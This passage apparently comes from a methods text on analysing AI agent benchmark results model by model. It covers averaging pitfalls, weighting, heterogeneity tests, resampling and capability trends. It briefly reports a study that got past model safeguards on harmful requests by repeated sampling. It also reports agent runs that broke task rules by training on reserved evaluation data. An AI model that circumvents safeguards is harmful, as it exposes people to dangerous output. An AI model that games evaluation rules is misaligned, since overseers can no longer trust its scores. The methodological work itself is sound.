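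In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. As the chapter explains, a curve does so if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on *x*, the variable on the horizontal axis. The curve *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² meets this condition, so the average of several such curves has the same form, and its coefficients are the averages of the individual ones. The exponential curve *y* = *a* + *b*e^(−*cx*) doesn't meet the condition, because *c* is in the exponent. The abrupt failures in the table don't meet it either, because the parameter that varies between models is the position of the drop.

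When each model has a constant risk of failure per hour, averaging over models can make the risk appear to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose one model's success rate halves with every additional hour of task length, and another's halves with every additional four hours. On four-hour tasks they succeed 6.25% and 50% of the time, for an average of 28%. On eight-hour tasks they succeed 0.4% and 25% of the time, for an average of 12.7%. The average falls by 72% over the first four hours but by only 55% over the next four, because nearly all of the remaining successes on longer tasks come from the better model.

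Such an average can resemble a *power law*, in which *y* is proportional to a fixed power of *x* and the relative rate of change slows as *x* grows. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes simulations in which averages of many kinds of individual curves, including exponentials, tended to look like power laws. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) supports the result for exponentials with mathematical analysis. Psychologists long believed that skills improve with practice according to a power law, until a study in 2000 examined people individually and found that exponential curves fitted better. The study attributed the earlier belief to averaged data.

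A similar pattern appears when language models try the same problem many times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, start from a puzzle. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. Yet earlier studies had found that the average over many problems follows a power law. (They measured the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare.)

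The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1).

After nine attempts, 10% of problems remain unsolved on average, and after 99 attempts, 1% do. For a single problem with *p* = 0.5, the chance of failure after nine attempts is only 0.2%. The model soon solves the easy problems, so the average increasingly depends on the few problems with a tiny chance of success per attempt.

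Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears if and only if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). If the problems are spread evenly, *b* is 1. They confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems with data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from several larger models on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting past the model's safeguards. For one model, Llama 3 8B, every request succeeded within the available number of attempts. It had no cluster of nearly impossible requests, and its average fell faster than a power law.

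Analysing each model separately still averages over tasks, and that average can also mislead. A single model's success rate may decline gradually with task length because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, even if the model solves some tasks every time and fails the others every time.

The averaged curve is still the right one for some questions, such as how many problems a model will solve after 1,000 attempts, and the power law describes it correctly. But results on individual problems can improve even that forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the spread of success rates across problems and derived the power law's exponent from it. In tests on artificial data, this gave a relative error about ten times smaller than fitting a power law directly to the averages.

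When curves have the same shape but different positions, analysts can average the positions instead of the heights. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives the example of five people whose error rates rise equally fast with difficulty but who differ in ability, and calls simple averaging clearly wrong in such cases. For the five models in the table, analysts could find the length at which each model fails, then report that the median limit is one hour and that every model fails abruptly. This requires enough runs to locate each model's limit. Curves for individual models are noisier than averages, and *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) treats the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between two kinds of risk.

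### When a pooled average is the right number

A pooled average is the right number when a decision affects several models at once. Suppose a company maintains one harness and lets its staff choose the model. The expected score of a run is then the average of the models' scores, weighted by how often staff use each model. The company can use this average to decide whether to adopt a new version of the harness, even if one model accounts for most of the difference or some models' gains offset others' losses, because the decision affects all of its runs.

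The weight given to each model can decide which harness has the higher average score. If a company's staff used only GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B, Goose would have the higher expected score on tasks like those in Harness-Bench as long as Qwen accounted for less than about 6% of runs. Above that share, Qwen's 39-point loss in Goose would outweigh Terra's 2.6-point gain. Even below that share, the company might choose OpenCode despite its lower average, to avoid serving any group of users badly.

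Pooling also helps when the effect is similar for all models, because the average is then more precise than the estimate for any one model. Harness-Bench gives some support for using a shared harness, since choosing a separate harness for each model barely changed the mean score on new tasks. It did, however, raise the share of tasks with full credit.

Averages over benchmarks can be useful for a similar reason. Hardy and colleagues estimated the *reliability* of model rankings, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects the differences being measured. For ranking models across varied tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with the same number of tasks spread over nine. A model's special aptitude for one benchmark distorts the ranking less when that benchmark is one of nine. Averaging helps in this way only if the goal is a general ranking.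 If someone needs a customer service agent, the score should include a model's special aptitude for customer service.

The right weights depend on the purpose, so anyone who publishes a pooled average has to state them. "Equal weights" is ambiguous because it could mean equal weights for models or for developers. Harness-Bench includes three models from OpenAI, two each from Z.ai and DeepSeek, and one each from three other developers, so weighting each model equally gives OpenAI 30% of the total weight. The table shows the same scores averaged with three sets of weights.

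| Weights | OpenCode minus Goose | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all ten models | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| Equal for all six developers | +8.2 | −0.9 |
| Equal for the three GPT-5.6 models, zero for the rest | −1.5 | +1.9 |

The weights in each row suit a legitimate question, and those in the last row reverse both comparisons. Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can therefore favour either harness. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, and publishing the score for every pairing of model and harness lets readers apply their own weights.

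Huang proposes measuring how much a lead depends on the weights with a *sign-flip radius*, which is based on the smallest shift in weights that would erase the lead. He applies it to groups of tasks, but the calculation also works for models. If the models start with equal weights, erasing OpenCode's lead over Goose requires moving about 18 percentage points of weight, mostly from Qwen to GPT-5.6 Terra. Erasing Codex's lead over Claude Code requires moving less than 4 points, from Kimi-K3 to GPT-5.6 Luna.

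A lead that holds up under large changes in the weights may still be due to chance. When Huang compared each pair of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving every repository equal weight, 39 of the 45 comparisons were too imprecise or too close to show a winner, and he classified only one as sensitive to the weights. That count of one may understate how much the weights matter, because his procedure checks precision first and gives each comparison only one label.

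## How to analyse each model separately

A *per-model analysis* estimates an effect and its uncertainty separately for each model, before any averaging over models. The effect may come from a different harness, a new tool or a changed instruction. The steps below are in the order an analyst should take them, because some choices are fair only if made before seeing the scores.

### Fix the claim and the treatment of failed runs

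"Harness A is better than harness B" can mean that A is better on average over the models tested, that it is better for every one of them, or that it never lowers a model's score by more than some tolerable amount. These claims need different evidence. Suppose A truly adds 5 points to each of ten models, and each model's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. Each model then has a 70% chance of showing a gain that is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level, meaning that its 95% interval excludes zero. The chance that all ten do is only about 3%, if the estimates are independent, so an analyst who requires a significant gain for every model will nearly always miss a benefit that every model receives. The claim that no model loses more than 3 points is easier to support, because it requires only that every interval lie above −3, which would happen about 80% of the time.

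How runs that end abnormally are scored can decide which harness ranks first. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3 scored 31.1% in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex CLI. These official scores include correct patches from runs that ended abnormally. When Zhang and colleagues counted only successes from validly completed runs, DeepAgents dropped to 25.6% and Codex CLI stayed at 30.6%.

Timeouts raise the same problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, compared their own harness with five others, using six models. EvoX came first with 388 successes in 691 task attempts (56.2%), just ahead of a harness called Pi with 386 (55.9%). They counted a run that timed out as a failure even if its result passed the tests, which happened four times with EvoX and six times with Pi. Counting those runs as successes would give both harnesses 392.

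Some runs finish but break the rules of the task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeatedly gave agents the same machine-learning task, which was to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the program's AUC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one) on a million flights that the agent never saw. The main experiment ran each pairing of three harnesses and two models 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, mostly by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation or by using information from the other flights in the batch being scored.

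With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, the harness Hermes leads OpenCode by 0.7427 to 0.7417 when all runs are counted. When only runs that followed the rules are counted, OpenCode leads by 0.7400 to 0.7379. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but a leaderboard would rank a different harness first in each case.

The right rule for scoring failed runs depends on the purpose. Someone who can inspect and use what an agent leaves behind may want to give credit for a correct patch from a crashed run, while someone who runs agents unattended may not. An analyst can choose the rule that matches the claim, apply it to every pairing of model and harness, and report whether another reasonable rule would change the result. Runs that fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a provider outage, are better rerun or excluded, as long as the analyst decides which failures qualify without looking at which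 pairings benefit.

### Use the same tasks for every model

For each model, the estimated effect is the mean of the paired differences between its task scores in the two harnesses. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

Yao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.4 points higher in Codex than in Nanobot (interval 4.1 to 10.8) on the 274 general tasks of Harness-Bench. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.6 points higher in OpenClaw than in Nanobot (interval 3.0 to 10.2). The interval widths imply standard errors of about 1.7 and 1.8 points, a rough guide to the precision of such estimates with 274 tasks and one run each.

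Every model should attempt the same tasks. Otherwise, a difference between two models' effects may come from the tasks. This is easy to get wrong when some runs are invalid. Zhang, Sun and colleagues planned 792 task-model combinations (132 tasks and six models) and kept the 691 for which all six harnesses had a valid result. The harnesses are therefore comparable within each model. But a task could be dropped for one model and kept for another, so a comparison of EvoX's advantage between two models may use slightly different tasks for each.

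Models may also lack the abilities that some tasks require. Zhang and colleagues excluded DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview from their six-benchmark summaries and compared it with the other models only on the four benchmarks it could attempt. Averaging each model's available results would have compared DeepSeek's effect on four kinds of work with the other models' effects on six.

If the claim concerns a single task, many repeated runs must take the place of multiple tasks. In the flight-delay experiment, the scores of identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing appeared better in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

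### Compare the effects, not their significance

Sorting the models into those with a significant effect and those without is misleading, because models with similar effects can end up in different groups. If each of the ten differences between Claude Code and Codex from the previous section has a standard error of 2 points, only the one for Kimi-K3 is significant. Kimi-K3 scored 5.1 points lower in Claude Code, with an interval from −9.0 to −1.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3.5 points lower, with an interval from −7.4 to +0.4. The two estimates differ by only 1.6 points.

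The data fit very well with Claude Code having the same effect on Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two estimated effects differ by only 1.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points if the estimates are independent. The estimate for Kimi-K3 is just past the threshold for significance and the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is just short of it, but this doesn't show that Claude Code hurts only Kimi-K3. To show that two models respond differently, an analyst has to estimate the difference between the two effects and compute an interval for that difference.

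The contrast looks stronger in an example from the flight-delay experiment, where the question is whether the effect of switching models depends on the harness. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash raised the average score by 0.0062 in Hermes, about 2.7 standard errors above zero, and by 0.0003 in OpenCode, indistinguishable from zero. The difference between these gains is 0.0059, with a standard error of 0.0030. After Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka adjusted for comparing three pairs of harnesses, the *p-value* was 0.095, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme about 10% of the time. It therefore remained uncertain whether the harnesses differed, even though the gain was clear in only one of them.

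Comparing effects takes much more data than estimating one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

runs per pairing ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two averages. A difference between two effects involves four averages instead of two, which doubles its variance, so the 16 becomes 32. And if the effects differ by half as much as the original gap, the required number rises by another factor of four. An experiment just large enough to detect an effect would then need eight times as many runs to show that one model's effect is half as large again as another's.

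Effects can also be significant for two models but differ greatly in size. If the standard error is 2 points, OpenCode's advantage over Goose is significant for both Gemma-4-31B (6.6 points) and Qwen3.8-27B (39.2 points). Counting significant results can also miss a small effect that every model shares. If all ten models gained 2.5 points with the same standard error, none of the gains would be significant alone, but the average gain would be about four times its standard error if the estimates were independent.

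The signs and sizes of the effects are more informative. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) covers reasoning models rather than agents, but it reports an effect for every combination of five models and four benchmarks. The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning three quarters of the way through and had the model continue again from that point. In all 20 combinations, the model reached its original answer again more often when that answer was correct than when it was wrong.

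The 20 combinations share models and problems, so their positive signs aren't independent, and the probability of getting all 20 by chance isn't the one in a million it would be for coin tosses. With only five models, five positive signs have a probability of 1 in 32, so the sizes matter as well. The gap between the rates for correct and wrong answers ranged from 7 to 60 percentage points, and Nemotron2-9B had the smallest gap on all four benchmarks. The effect therefore has the same direction for every model tested but varies in size.

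Another result from the same experiments is less uniform. Iwase and colleagues used the reappearance of an answer to predict whether it was correct, and this beat every alternative they compared in 15 of the 20 combinations. Three of the five exceptions involve Nemotron2-9B and two involve GPT-OSS-120B. For Nemotron2-9B, a method based on the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true did better on three of the four benchmarks, so the overall finding that reappearance works best in most settings does not hold for that model.

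### Remove each model in turn

The next check, the *leave-one-model-out check*, is to recompute the pooled result with each model left out in turn. This shows whether the conclusion depends on a single model. For example, OpenCode's lead over Goose depends largely on Qwen3.8-27B.

Zhang and colleagues applied it to an index of how well each harness serves several models. For each model and benchmark, the index divides a harness's score, counting only validly completed runs, by the best score among the four harnesses. It averages these ratios over six benchmarks, then combines the models with a geometric mean, which penalises a harness that does badly with any one model. The table shows the index for all three models that could run on every benchmark, and then with each one removed in turn.

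| Models included | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.5 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 64.2 |
| Without MiniMax M3 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| Without Kimi K2.7 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 | 65.7 |
| Without Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.0 | 74.9 | 66.1 | 60.9 |

OpenCode stayed first by more than six points whichever model was removed, but Codex CLI overtook Pi CLI for second place when Kimi K2.7 was removed. Zhang and colleagues also removed each benchmark in turn. OpenCode again stayed first, while Codex CLI moved between second place and last.

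OpenCode's stable first place does not mean that it is the best harness for every model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Codex CLI had a higher index than OpenCode, 91.2 against 88.6, although their intervals overlap heavily. To test how much someone might lose when choosing a harness for a new model, Zhang and colleagues chose a harness using two of the models and then checked how it did on the third. They chose OpenCode every time. It was the best harness for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7, and 2.7 points short of the best for Qwen. The test is small, with only three models, and all three had already contributed to the published ranking.

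Removing one model at a time can also miss a result that depends on two. EvoX's success rate was about 3 points above the average of the other five harnesses, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that its advantage stays positive whichever model they exclude. The advantages for individual models look quite different:

| Model | EvoX minus the average of the other five harnesses (points) |
|---|---|
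| GLM-5.3 | +10.7 |
| Kimi K3 | +7.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −1.3 |

Without GLM-5.3, the advantage is about 1.5 points, because Kimi K3 still raises the average. Without Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 keeps the average positive. Without both, the simple average for the remaining four models is −0.25. The claim that EvoX helps these models on average therefore passes the leave-one-out check, even though the data give no sign of a benefit for four of the six. Looking at the list of effects first would show this, so the check supplements the list but doesn't replace it.

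### Test whether the effects vary more than noise

Estimated effects will differ between models even if the true effects are identical. *Cochran's Q*, a test that statisticians use when they combine the results of several studies, measures whether the estimates differ more than their standard errors would lead one to expect:

Q = Σ (*d*ₘ − *d̄*)² / SEₘ²

Here *d*ₘ is the estimated effect for model *m*, SEₘ is its standard error, and *d̄* is the average effect, giving more weight to more precise estimates. If all *k* models have the same true effect and their estimates are independent, Q averages *k* − 1, the *degrees of freedom*. A much larger Q is evidence that the true effects differ.

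The ten differences between Claude Code and Codex average −0.3 points. Kimi-K3's difference of −5.1 is 4.8 points from that average. If each difference has a standard error of 2 points, Kimi-K3 adds (4.8/2)², or about 5.8, to the total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds 2.7 and the other eight models add 4.7 together, so the total is about 13, on 9 degrees of freedom.

Chance alone would push Q above 16.9 in 5% of experiments and above 13 in about 15%. By the usual standard, these data do not show that the choice between Claude Code and Codex affects the ten models differently. The spread of the estimated effects is also consistent with no difference between models. The highest and lowest estimates are 7.3 points apart, and with this much noise they would be about 6 points apart on average even if all ten true effects were identical.

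The result depends heavily on the assumed standard error. The two intervals that Yao and colleagues report for other pairs of harnesses imply standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points, which would put Q between about 16 and 18, on either side of the threshold. Computing the ten standard errors from the scores on individual tasks would remove this guesswork, but the result would still depend on Kimi-K3. Without that model, and with the original standard error of 2 points, Q falls to 6.7 on 8 degrees of freedom, below the average of 8 expected by chance.

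A value below the threshold doesn't mean that the effects are equal either. If the true effects of the two harnesses varied between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, as much as the noise, Q would exceed 16.9 only about half the time, so it is useful to estimate the variation as well as test for it. The ten estimates have a variance of 5.9, and noise with a standard error of 2 accounts for 4.0 of that. The remaining 1.9 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between the models' true effects. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true value could be zero.

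Larger variation is easy to detect. For OpenCode and Goose, the same assumption gives a Q of about 340, nearly all of it from Qwen3.8-27B. Without Qwen, Q is 15.6, just above the threshold of 15.5 for nine models. Without Gemma-4-31B as well, Q is 7.1 on 7 degrees of freedom. So one model clearly responds very differently from the rest, the evidence about a second is borderline, and the test detects nothing unusual among the remaining eight.

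### Resample whole tasks

The threshold of 16.9 assumes that the ten estimates are independent, but all ten models attempted the same tasks. If a task happens to suit Claude Code, several models may do better on it in Claude Code, and their estimated effects will rise together. Using the same tasks is still the right design because it makes the models comparable, but the analysis has to allow for the resulting correlation between the estimates.

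An invented example with two models and four tasks shows what can go wrong. Each number is the score in harness A minus the score in harness B.

| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 minus Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +60 | +50 | +10 |
| 2 | −40 | −50 | +10 |
| 3 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Average | +10 | 0 | +10 |

The effect varies so much between tasks that each model's average has a standard error of about 21 points. But Model 1 gains exactly 10 points more than Model 2 on every task, so the difference between their averages would barely change with a different selection of similar tasks. Treating the two averages as independent would give that difference a standard error of 29 points and hide the pattern.

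Real correlations are much weaker than in this example, but they can still matter. If the estimated effects have the same correlation *ρ* for every pair of models, the values of Q that arise by chance are multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. With a standard error of 2 points, a correlation of about 0.22 would be enough to make the Q of 13 for Claude Code and Codex significant. The standard test would then be too cautious. Other patterns of correlation can cause other errors in the test.

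Analysts can avoid the independence assumption by resampling whole tasks, a form of the *bootstrap*. For the ten models in Claude Code and Codex, it works as follows:

1. Draw 274 tasks at random from the 274 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, keep the scores of all ten models in both harnesses.
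3. Recompute the ten effects, their average and any difference of interest, such as the one between Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or so. The middle 95% of the values of each quantity form its interval.

Keeping all the scores for a task together when resampling preserves the correlations between models. If an unusual task raises every model's effect, it raises them all in every resample that includes it, so the differences between models stay stable. Drawing tasks separately for each model would lose these correlations.

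Testing whether the effects vary requires knowing how Q is distributed when all models have the same effect. Before resampling, the analyst therefore adds a separate constant to each model's task differences so that all ten models have the same average. The p-value is the share of resamples in which Q is at least as large as its original value.

Yao et al. and Zhang et al. both resample whole tasks. Zhang et al. also keep all four runs of each task together and recompute the best harness for every model and benchmark in each resample. On their index, Pi CLI leads Codex CLI by 3.5 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. The interval includes zero, so second place is uncertain because of the choice of tasks as well as the choice of models.

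The method treats tasks as independent, which may not be true. Many SWE-bench-45 tasks come from the same project, and some Harness-Bench tasks share a grading template. If such tasks tend to succeed or fail together, resampling whole groups gives more realistic intervals, although the intervals are rough when there are few groups. Resampling tasks also provides no evidence about models outside the experiment, because every resample contains the same ten models.

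### Confirm the result on new tasks

An analyst who looks at ten effects, removes models and compares pairs of models will usually find something interesting. The analyst can't use the same data to test whether it is real, because searching through many results tends to pick out the ones exaggerated by chance.

On Harness-Bench's general tasks, the average score is 68.5 points when each model uses the harness in which it scored highest, and 67.4 when every model uses OpenCode, the best single choice. The apparent gain of 1.1 points cannot be negative, because the comparison takes the highest of seven noisy scores for each model.

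Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the choice of harnesses on held-out tasks. They divided the tasks into five parts, chose the harnesses on four and measured the gain on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure 20 times with new divisions. Tasks with the same grading template stayed in the same part, so no harness was tested on a template that had been used to choose it. They defined "the same template" in two ways, which gives two results for each measure. The first column of figures below comes from their published averages for all 274 tasks.

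| Measure | Gain on the tasks used to choose | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (points) | +1.1 | −0.14 and +0.14 |
| Tasks with full credit (percentage points) | +3.0 | +2.5 and +2.7 |

Only the gain in full credit carries over to held-out tasks. It was positive in all 20 repetitions under both definitions. The repetitions are different splits of the same tasks and runs, so they show that the result does not depend on a lucky split, but they are not 20 independent confirmations.

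The gain in full credit also varies by model. On the full set of tasks, four of the ten models already had their highest rate of full credit in OpenCode, so a different harness would not improve it. The other six gained between 3.7 and 5.8 percentage points. Held-out results for each model would show which of these gains are real.

Choosing a harness task by task makes it easier to find patterns that do not last. Picking the better of Codex and OpenCode for each task after seeing both results would raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of full credit by 9.1 percentage points, which Yao and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Other models' results are little help in making the choice. Of the 56 tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed fully in just one of the two harnesses, only 21 also had a higher average score in that harness with the other nine models.

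The flight-delay experiment shows how a pattern noticed after the fact can look better supported than it is. In the main experiment, replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash helped the harness pi more than it helped OpenCode. A follow-up replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, and pi again gained more. Pi's extra gain over OpenCode was 0.0092 in the main experiment and 0.0097 in the follow-up, each more than three standard errors from zero, so the follow-up appears to confirm the pattern.

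But both comparisons start from the same runs on GLM-5.3 Flash, in which pi trailed OpenCode by 0.0039. If pi was unlucky in those runs, its gain looks too large in both comparisons. Only the scores on the new models are separate evidence. Pi led OpenCode by 0.0053 (2.4 standard errors) on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and by 0.0058 (2.6 standard errors) on GLM-5.3. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had planned the change of model but not the comparison between these two harnesses, and they call the pattern exploratory. Their adjustment for three pairs of harnesses corrects for the number of comparisons but not for the decision to look for a pattern.

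They also tested the agents' finished programs on a million flights from the following year. The extra gain for pi kept its direction but shrank from 0.0097 to 0.0023, or from 3.3 standard errors to 1.3. Almost every other difference shrank too, including the larger model's overall advantage, which remained clearly above zero, so the smaller gain doesn't refute the pattern. But the results on the later flights don't confirm a difference between the harnesses. Because the programs were the same, even a clear result would have shown only that the difference lasts into another year, not that it would appear in new runs.

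Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka propose a replication with another family of models and a comparison specified in advance. For a claim about Claude Code and Codex, the equivalent would be to predict that Kimi-K3 loses more in Claude Code than the other models do, set the number of tasks and the rule for failed runs, and then rerun all the pairings on tasks not used to form the prediction.

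## Whether a finding holds for weak and strong models

Once analysts have a separate estimate for each model, they can check whether the effect changes with *capability level* (how strong the model is). This matters most for models not yet tested, because those will mostly be stronger than today's. An effect can shrink as capability rises if the harness does something that strong models can do themselves. It can grow if only strong models can use a new tool. It can reverse if a fixed procedure helps weak models but hinders strong ones.

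### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose three models try a set of tasks with and without better documentation. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Without | With | Gain in points | Log-odds without | Log-odds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 | −2.94 | −1.94 |
| Middling | 50% | 73% | +23 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | 95% | 98% | +3 | 2.94 | 3.94 |

In percentage points, the documentation helps the middling model most and the strong one least. The last two columns use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

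log-odds = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

On this scale, all three models gain exactly 1, so the documentation multiplies each model's odds of success by about 2.7. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the effect appears to depend on capability. Conversely, rises from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but the first is 0.41 in log-odds and the second is 1.21.

Percentage points are better for showing how many more tasks an agent will complete. Log-odds are better for studying how the change works, such as whether it makes every task easier by the same amount. Analysts can report both and treat a trend that appears on only one scale with caution.

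Some patterns hold on any scale that preserves the order of success rates. If a change helps weak models and hurts strong ones, it does so on every such scale. If two models start with the same success rate and one loses more, that model loses more on every such scale.

### Floors and ceilings

A helpful change may barely raise a model's score because the tasks are too hard for it (a *floor effect*) or because it already solves nearly all of them (a *ceiling effect*). Either effect can be mistaken for a trend in how much the change helps as models become more capable. In the example above, a researcher who tested only the weak and middling models would conclude that documentation helps more as models improve, and one who tested only the middling and strong models would conclude that it helps less.

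Either problem can occur even when a model's average success rate is moderate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on half the tasks and a 95% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of success on every task raises those chances to 12.5% and 98%, but the average rises to only 55%. The same change would raise a model with a 50% chance on every task to 73%. Analysts therefore need to look at success rates on individual tasks.

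A ceiling effect can shrink a gain to almost nothing, but it can't turn a gain into a loss, so a reversal larger than chance would produce needs another explanation.

### Equal scores in one setting, unequal in another

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, found a model-dependent effect that neither the scale nor a ceiling easily explains. They took 18 customer service tasks from tau-bench and changed how the agent could reach the information and tools it needed. In one version, a single assistant held all the tools, and the agent knew this. In another, six participants each held some of the tools, did not announce what they could do, and never referred the agent to anyone else. Both versions used the same test of success.

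Four OpenAI models attempted each task three times in each version. Another language model, GPT-5.5, played the customer and the participants. The table lists the models in order of release, with success rates in percent.

| Model | One assistant | Six participants | Loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 13 | 63 ± 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 41 | 30 ± 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 63 | 11 ± 22 |
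| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 | 65 | 11 ± 21 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol both started at 76%, so GPT-5.2's loss is larger on any scale. None of the six possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain with one assistant, but five did with six participants. Hsu and Lu checked for floor and ceiling effects by removing every task that all four models solved or all four failed. This left 12 tasks with one assistant and 16 with six participants, and the number of pairs that differed stayed at zero and five.

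On a benchmark that used only the first version, these models would seem about equally good at customer service. With 18 tasks, it could detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. Hsu and Lu estimate that confirming the largest gap they observed would take about 249 tasks with one assistant and about 6 with six participants. These estimates are rough because they are based on the same results as the gap itself.

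The study clearly shows that one older model, GPT-5.2, lost more than three newer ones, but it gives less support to a steady trend across the four models. Hsu and Lu planned in advance to compare losses, but decided to compare pairs of models after seeing the data. They tested whether the gaps between models had widened. After they corrected for the number of tests, only three results were significant, and all three involved GPT-5.2.

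The cause is also uncertain. In 72 of the 118 failures with six participants, the agent approached a participant who held a missing fact but never obtained that fact. The logs can't show whether the agent asked badly or the simulated participant answered badly. The second version also differed from the first in several ways at once, including the number of participants, their specialisation and the lack of referrals.

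### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Yao and colleagues report that stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of harness. For each of the ten models in Harness-Bench, they used the average score over the seven harnesses as the measure of strength and the standard deviation of the seven scores as the measure of sensitivity. The *rank correlation* between the two was −0.76. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and runs from −1 if they are opposite to +1 if they are identical.)

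The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs. The last column applies the same calculation to their published rates of full credit.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation of score | Standard deviation of full-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
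| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 14.6 | 5.5 |

If the ten models were independent, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong only about 1% of the time. But the result depends on the two weakest models, Qwen and Gemma. The correlation is −0.67 without Qwen and −0.52 without both. With eight models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.52 about 20% of the time. Qwen and Gemma are also the only models that Yao and colleagues hosted themselves, so the two weakest models ran on a different type of server from the other eight.

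The two measures are not independent either, because both come from the same seven scores. A model that scores 65 in six harnesses and 25 in the seventh has an average of 59 and a standard deviation of 14, so one bad pairing makes it look both weak and sensitive to the harness. This is close to what happened to Qwen in Goose and Nanobot, since its best score, 65.1, is only about three points below DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best. Ranking the models by their median score, which one or two bad pairings can't lower much, weakens the correlation to −0.60.

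Comparisons between models from the same developer only partly support the reported trend. The two GLM models and the two DeepSeek models fit it, but among the three GPT-5.6 models, the strongest is the most sensitive to the harness. All of these differences are small. If the differences between harnesses have the standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points estimated earlier, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of a little over one point.

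The trend also depends on what counts as success. For the share of tasks with a score of at least 0.80, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.73, similar to the one for mean scores. For full credit, the correlation is +0.16, so the trend disappears. Without Qwen, the figures in the last column give +0.60, so stronger models varied more between harnesses. With nine models, that could also be due to chance.

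The harness can still affect a strong model's results. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average score, but its rate of full credit ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes.

### Larger token budgets

A limit on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, can also affect weak and strong models differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this at the UK AI Security Institute. The main experiment used three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same simple harness.

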